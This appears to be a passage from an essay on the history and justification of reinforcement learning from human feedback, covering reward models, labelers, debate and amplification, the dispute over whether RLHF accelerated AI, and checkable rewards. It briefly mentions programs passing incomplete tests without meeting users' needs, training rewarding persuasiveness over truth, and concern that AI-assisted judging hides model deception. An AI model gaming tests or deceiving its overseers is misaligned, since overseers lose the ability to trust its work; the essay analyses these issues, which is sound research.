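The second condition excludes reward shaping and all other help toward an existing goal, including Whitehead's critic. The third excludes Abbeel and Ng's driver, who demonstrated the task in advance. TAMER fails the fourth because the trainer has to watch the agent as it acts. The 2017 preference system meets all four. Kaufmann and colleagues compare their survey with 13 earlier ones on related subjects. They judge that only four of those focus mainly on objectives that people define, and none meets all four conditions.

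Kaufmann and colleagues allow more kinds of feedback in RLHF than preference-based reinforcement learning, which mostly used comparisons and rankings. They also include corrections, advice, facial expressions and ordinary language. A push on a robot's arm can therefore count as RLHF, but only if it conveys the goal rather than just speeding up learning.

Some of the apparent change of purpose is therefore a change in terminology. Anyone who uses this definition to write a history of RLHF will find that people always gave feedback to specify the goal, because the definition excludes work in which they gave it for another reason.

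In 2019, two years after the preference experiments, the two justifications for human feedback still overlapped. Zhang and colleagues listed preferences as one of five kinds of human guidance, alongside evaluative feedback, high-level goals, records of where people direct their attention, and recordings of behaviour without the underlying actions. They introduced such guidance as "sources of domain knowledge to speed up learning". Preference learning had been designed to convey goals that nobody could code, but their scheme also treated it as one of several ways to speed up deep reinforcement learning.

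Research on RLHF also became disconnected from older work on conveying goals. Lambert and colleagues observe that writing on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although both methods infer a reward function from people. They attribute this mainly to researchers having arrived at a stable method through engineering.

### Reward models, labels and the people who supply them

The page counts in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey give a rough idea of the field's priorities. The survey spends about twelve pages on training reward models, three of them on getting more out of each piece of feedback. Another five deal with choosing which questions to ask. The difficulties of human labelling get about three pages, and so does training the policy, which was Whitehead's whole subject. The survey defines its field by reward models, so it naturally dwells on them, but the proportions also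 show how much effort now goes into reducing the number of labels needed.

Specialists in human–computer interaction give more attention to teaching interfaces. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi record how the person communicates with each agent, such as through buttons, voice commands, facial expressions or a game controller. They also record whether the agent asks for help or the person volunteers it. Grid worlds are popular with these researchers partly because anyone can understand one without training.

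Metz and colleagues complain that RLHF researchers often disregard human factors. They write that comparisons have become so common that people use "RLHF" as if it meant learning from preferences alone. To show the value of other kinds of feedback, they describe a robot that arrives in a new home and has to learn where its owners keep things. An owner could show the robot the right shelf or comment on its actions, which would be much quicker than judging pairs of video clips. The robot would also have to explain itself well enough for the owner to see what it had misunderstood.

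Comparisons are easy to collect for a chatbot. Labelers read two replies on a screen and click on the one they prefer, and thousands of people can do this with little training. Comparisons suited ChatGPT, the product that made RLHF famous, which may be why researchers spent so little time looking for alternatives.

Safety researchers had another reason to study the people who give feedback. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that learning values from people depends on how well people reason and on when their biases mislead them. Machine learning researchers are seldom trained to study these questions. Irving and Askell suggested experiments that involve no machine learning. In one, two people play the part of AI systems and argue for different answers to a question, and a third person, who knows less about the subject,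 tries to pick the right answer. If human judges cannot do this, there is little reason to trust their judgment of debates between AI systems.

Earlier researchers had studied trainers to find out what a button press meant, but Irving and Askell wanted to know whether human judgement was good enough to serve as the goal. Later critics also questioned companies' practices. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues pointed out that developers tested their finished chatbots heavily but rarely released or rigorously evaluated the reward models used to train them. They wrote questions for developers about the data, the model and the optimization. That same year, other researchers catalogued RLHF's open problems and proposed standards for auditing and disclosure.

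Label efficiency mattered for safety as well as cost. According to Christiano's account in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to evaluate its actions by their expected consequences. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that learning from such expensive evaluations was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems, such as what to do when people cannot evaluate the consequences. The 2017 experiments were meant to overcome this practical objection.

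Christiano considered using feedback generated by a program, because that would have been enough to show that the amount of feedback required was manageable. Dario Amodei, then his manager and now head of Anthropic, argued that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

Around 2018, researchers were considering three proposals for the next step. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, a person works with several AI assistants, a new system learns to do what the whole team can do, and copies of that system become the next assistants. In debate, proposed by Irving, two systems argue and a person judges, as in the experiments without machine learning. The third proposal was recursive reward modelling. All three depend on learning from expensive human judgments, so they would have been impractical with a method that needed millions of labels.

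### Safety research or product development

In his January 2023 essay, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended work on RLHF against the charge that it had mainly made AI more profitable. He argued that researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, that more ambitious proposals use the same components, and that people who only theorize never find out which complicated plans are feasible.

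Christiano also gave reasons to think the harm was small. Few of the people advancing AI worked on safety, and others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. Holding RLHF back might also have created an *overhang*, a growing gap between what AI systems could do and what people realized they could do, which could close suddenly later, when the systems were more dangerous. In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

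Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft worth about $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano found this figure absurd until he learned that Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. By the end, they disagreed less than they had at the start. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

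Both estimates are little more than guesses. Their remaining disagreement was over how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to RLHF, and there is some evidence on that question.

The best comparison available at the time was between two OpenAI models. According to the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, text-davinci-002 seems to have been trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 showed a real but modest improvement, and thought ChatGPT owed its success more to its free and convenient chat window than to this improvement. One commenter who had tried both generations thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue.

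The two models may have differed in other ways, such as their data. More importantly, human judgement had shaped both, so comparing them can suggest what reinforcement learning adds to human feedback but gives little evidence of how well a chatbot would do without any feedback. Christiano could be right that RLHF was dispensable in the narrow sense, and ChatGPT could still have been unusable if nobody had judged its answers.

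Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically after its release in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which was an outsider's guess, its behaviour would show what ChatGPT might have been like without RLHF. But another participant noted that earlier models trained without RLHF lacked some of Sydney's faults, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

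Three years later, Ngo (2026) made the fullest case against Christiano in *What just happened?*. Drawing on experience at DeepMind and OpenAI, Ngo argues that safety researchers did much to advance AI's capabilities at three leading companies. At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot presented as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, had doubted that the method would work, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues had described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that they had to build the assistant first, rather than making an existing one safer.

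Some of Ngo's evidence is weaker. As evidence that RLHF mattered, Ngo cites people's preference for a small InstructGPT model over one more than a hundred times its size, and assumes the larger model had already had imitation training. But Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3 for that comparison, which had neither imitation training nor RLHF, so the result shows the value of the whole procedure and cannot separate the effects of the two. Ngo also relies in places on memory and on second-hand accounts of what colleagues believed.

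The objection to the overhang argument is harder to answer. Ngo argues that the same reasoning could excuse speeding up anything. A researcher who works on algorithms can assume that hardware will be the bottleneck later, and one who works on investment can assume that something else will be. If each speeds up a different part, no bottleneck remains to slow progress. Ngo concludes that people who so often achieve the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with power, but does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

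Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the simpler argument that practical alignment work speeds up AI, whatever the researchers intend, because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. In Nielsen's view, the public would have paid little attention to ChatGPT if it had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its release in 2016. Nielsen later questioned, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), whether alignment was the right goal at all.

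One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' contribution made no difference, and if they would not have, it sped up dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something earlier, or in a different way, also makes a difference. His reply answers the commenter's argument, but it applies to the harms of the researchers' work as much as to the benefits.

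RLHF clearly helped make chatbots usable, and even Christiano called it increasingly important to business. Whether it also served safety depends largely on what came next, since Christiano had justified it as a first step toward overseeing systems that people cannot judge unaided. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came, because companies handed more and more of the judging to AI. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, by a researcher at Anthropic, treats RLHF as a foundation for "constitutional AI, scalable supervision, and model-assisted evaluations". The two sides are looking at much the same research but disagree about whether using AI judges extends human oversight or gives it up.

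*Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes a more basic objection, that RLHF, debate and amplification all reward whatever people find convincing, whether or not it is true. If that is right, debate and amplification, the next step after RLHF, would have the same fault.

The argument has since become partly about people. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. A critic responded to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* by arguing for disaffiliation from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, on the grounds that Christiano's worldview had been the biggest single influence on its strategy.

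### Other causes of the change

The people who moved toward specification often gave safety as their reason, but other things were changing at the same time.

Deep learning allowed researchers to learn a reward function from the pixels of a video game, which the methods of 2011 could not have done. It also increased the number of samples that learning required, which gave researchers a new reason to use human feedback to speed it up. Deep learning therefore supported both purposes of human feedback, as the two Atari projects of 2017 show. They used similar networks to learn from people, but Deep TAMER was meant to save data and Christiano and colleagues' system was meant to convey goals.

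Cheap simulation explains more of the change. When an agent can practise for 70 hours at almost no cost, a person who halves that time contributes little. Speed should then matter most where practice is still expensive, and robotics is indeed where the speed-up justification has lasted. But cheap practice removes one reason for involving people without creating another, since most simulated games already come with a score that can serve as the reward.

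Language models created a need for human feedback because no formula scores a conversation, so anyone who wanted to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning had to get the reward from somewhere else. This probably did more than anything else to make specification the usual reason for using human feedback, though the reason had already appeared in the work on Cobot and in Abbeel and Ng's driving example. Christiano's group had also tried language in mid-2017, building a prototype on an older kind of network, but it did not look good enough to scale up.

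In Ngo's history, safety research was part of the reason OpenAI built larger language models, so the influence of language models on research priorities is hard to separate from that of the safety teams. Amodei led the push to build larger models at OpenAI and justified it partly by the needs of safety research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving recalled that when early models did not follow instructions, the team decided to make them stronger.

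When Irving moved there from OpenAI, DeepMind's few language researchers were mostly teaching characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions. The company began work on its first large language model in 2020, after he arrived. Safety researchers therefore helped create the systems that later made human feedback indispensable. These systems also relied on the transformer, a network design invented by Google researchers with no stated interest in alignment, and on OpenAI's first work on pretraining it to generate text, which Alec Radford led.

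ChatGPT came too late to have caused the shift in justification, because InstructGPT was already in use and its designers had published their reasons. But ChatGPT made the method and its new justification more widely known. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Chatbot developers wanted to copy a method that only a few laboratories had used, and value specification became the familiar reason for using it.

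### Checkable answers and AI feedback

Since 2025, some of the most prominent reinforcement learning has gone back to coded rewards. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a language model on mathematics and programming problems. The reward came from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests. One version, R1-Zero, started this training directly after pretraining, without first imitating worked solutions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

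This is close to the problem Whitehead described in 1991, in which a learner gets a reward for reaching the goal but must search a long time to find it, except that here nobody needed a critic. A pretrained language model solves some of the problems from the start, by luck or skill, so it earns some rewards without a long random search. Cheap computing makes the rest of the search practical.

DeepSeek brought human preferences back where correctness was not enough, even though its project was known for doing without human judges. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, but the reward rule did not penalize these faults because neither makes an answer wrong. For the next version, DeepSeek started from several thousand readable examples, added a reward for keeping to one language, and used reward models of human preferences for general requests.

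People also decide what the rules reward, because they choose the problems and write the answer key or the tests. If the tests are incomplete, a program can pass them without doing what its user needs. The specification is then at fault, as it was with coded rewards before 2017.

AI feedback replaces the human labeler with a model that judges responses against written principles, though the model still relies on earlier human judgements. Christiano mentions that OpenAI's researchers discussed a version of this early on. If models became good enough at predicting human judgements, developers might not need to collect any new ones. The backflip needed 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 in 2021. By this reasoning, the number could fall to zero and human judgement would still define the goal.

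The number of labels is a poor measure of how much people contribute to the goal, but a better guide to how much they can check. A developer who collects no new human judgements will not find out where the model's idea of honesty differs from people's. Ngo suspects that Anthropic already uses AI assistance too widely to track reliably whether its models are deceiving it, though this is an impression, not a measurement.

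David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader case against relying on human judgement in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that human data was reaching its limits and that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. They objected that raters in RLHF usually judge an action before seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover a better strategy if the raters fail to recognize it as better.

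"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposed rewards based on what happens in the world. If a user asked an agent to improve their fitness, for example, the agent might combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then use the user's reports of satisfaction to adjust how it combined them. Human feedback can also be a reward of this kind when people report results they have experienced. Someone who has eaten a slice of cake can report whether it was good, while a rater who has only read the recipe has to predict it.

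In this scheme the person still specifies the goal, but by reporting on results instead of judging plans. Cobot's users did something similar when they rewarded remarks they had enjoyed. As with Cobot, people get bored and stop reporting. An agent that spends months with one user also has far more opportunity than Cobot had to change what satisfies that user.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert is less willing to do without preference data, regarding it as a hard-to-replace substitute for a formula that nobody can write.

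In 2026, developers ask people for help they cannot get elsewhere. Robotics teams still ask people to demonstrate tasks, provide examples of success, and take the controls when the robot gets stuck. Chatbot companies increasingly ask people to write and criticise the principles and grading criteria that AI judges apply. For mathematics and programming, they need people to set problems and notice when a correct answer is not useful.
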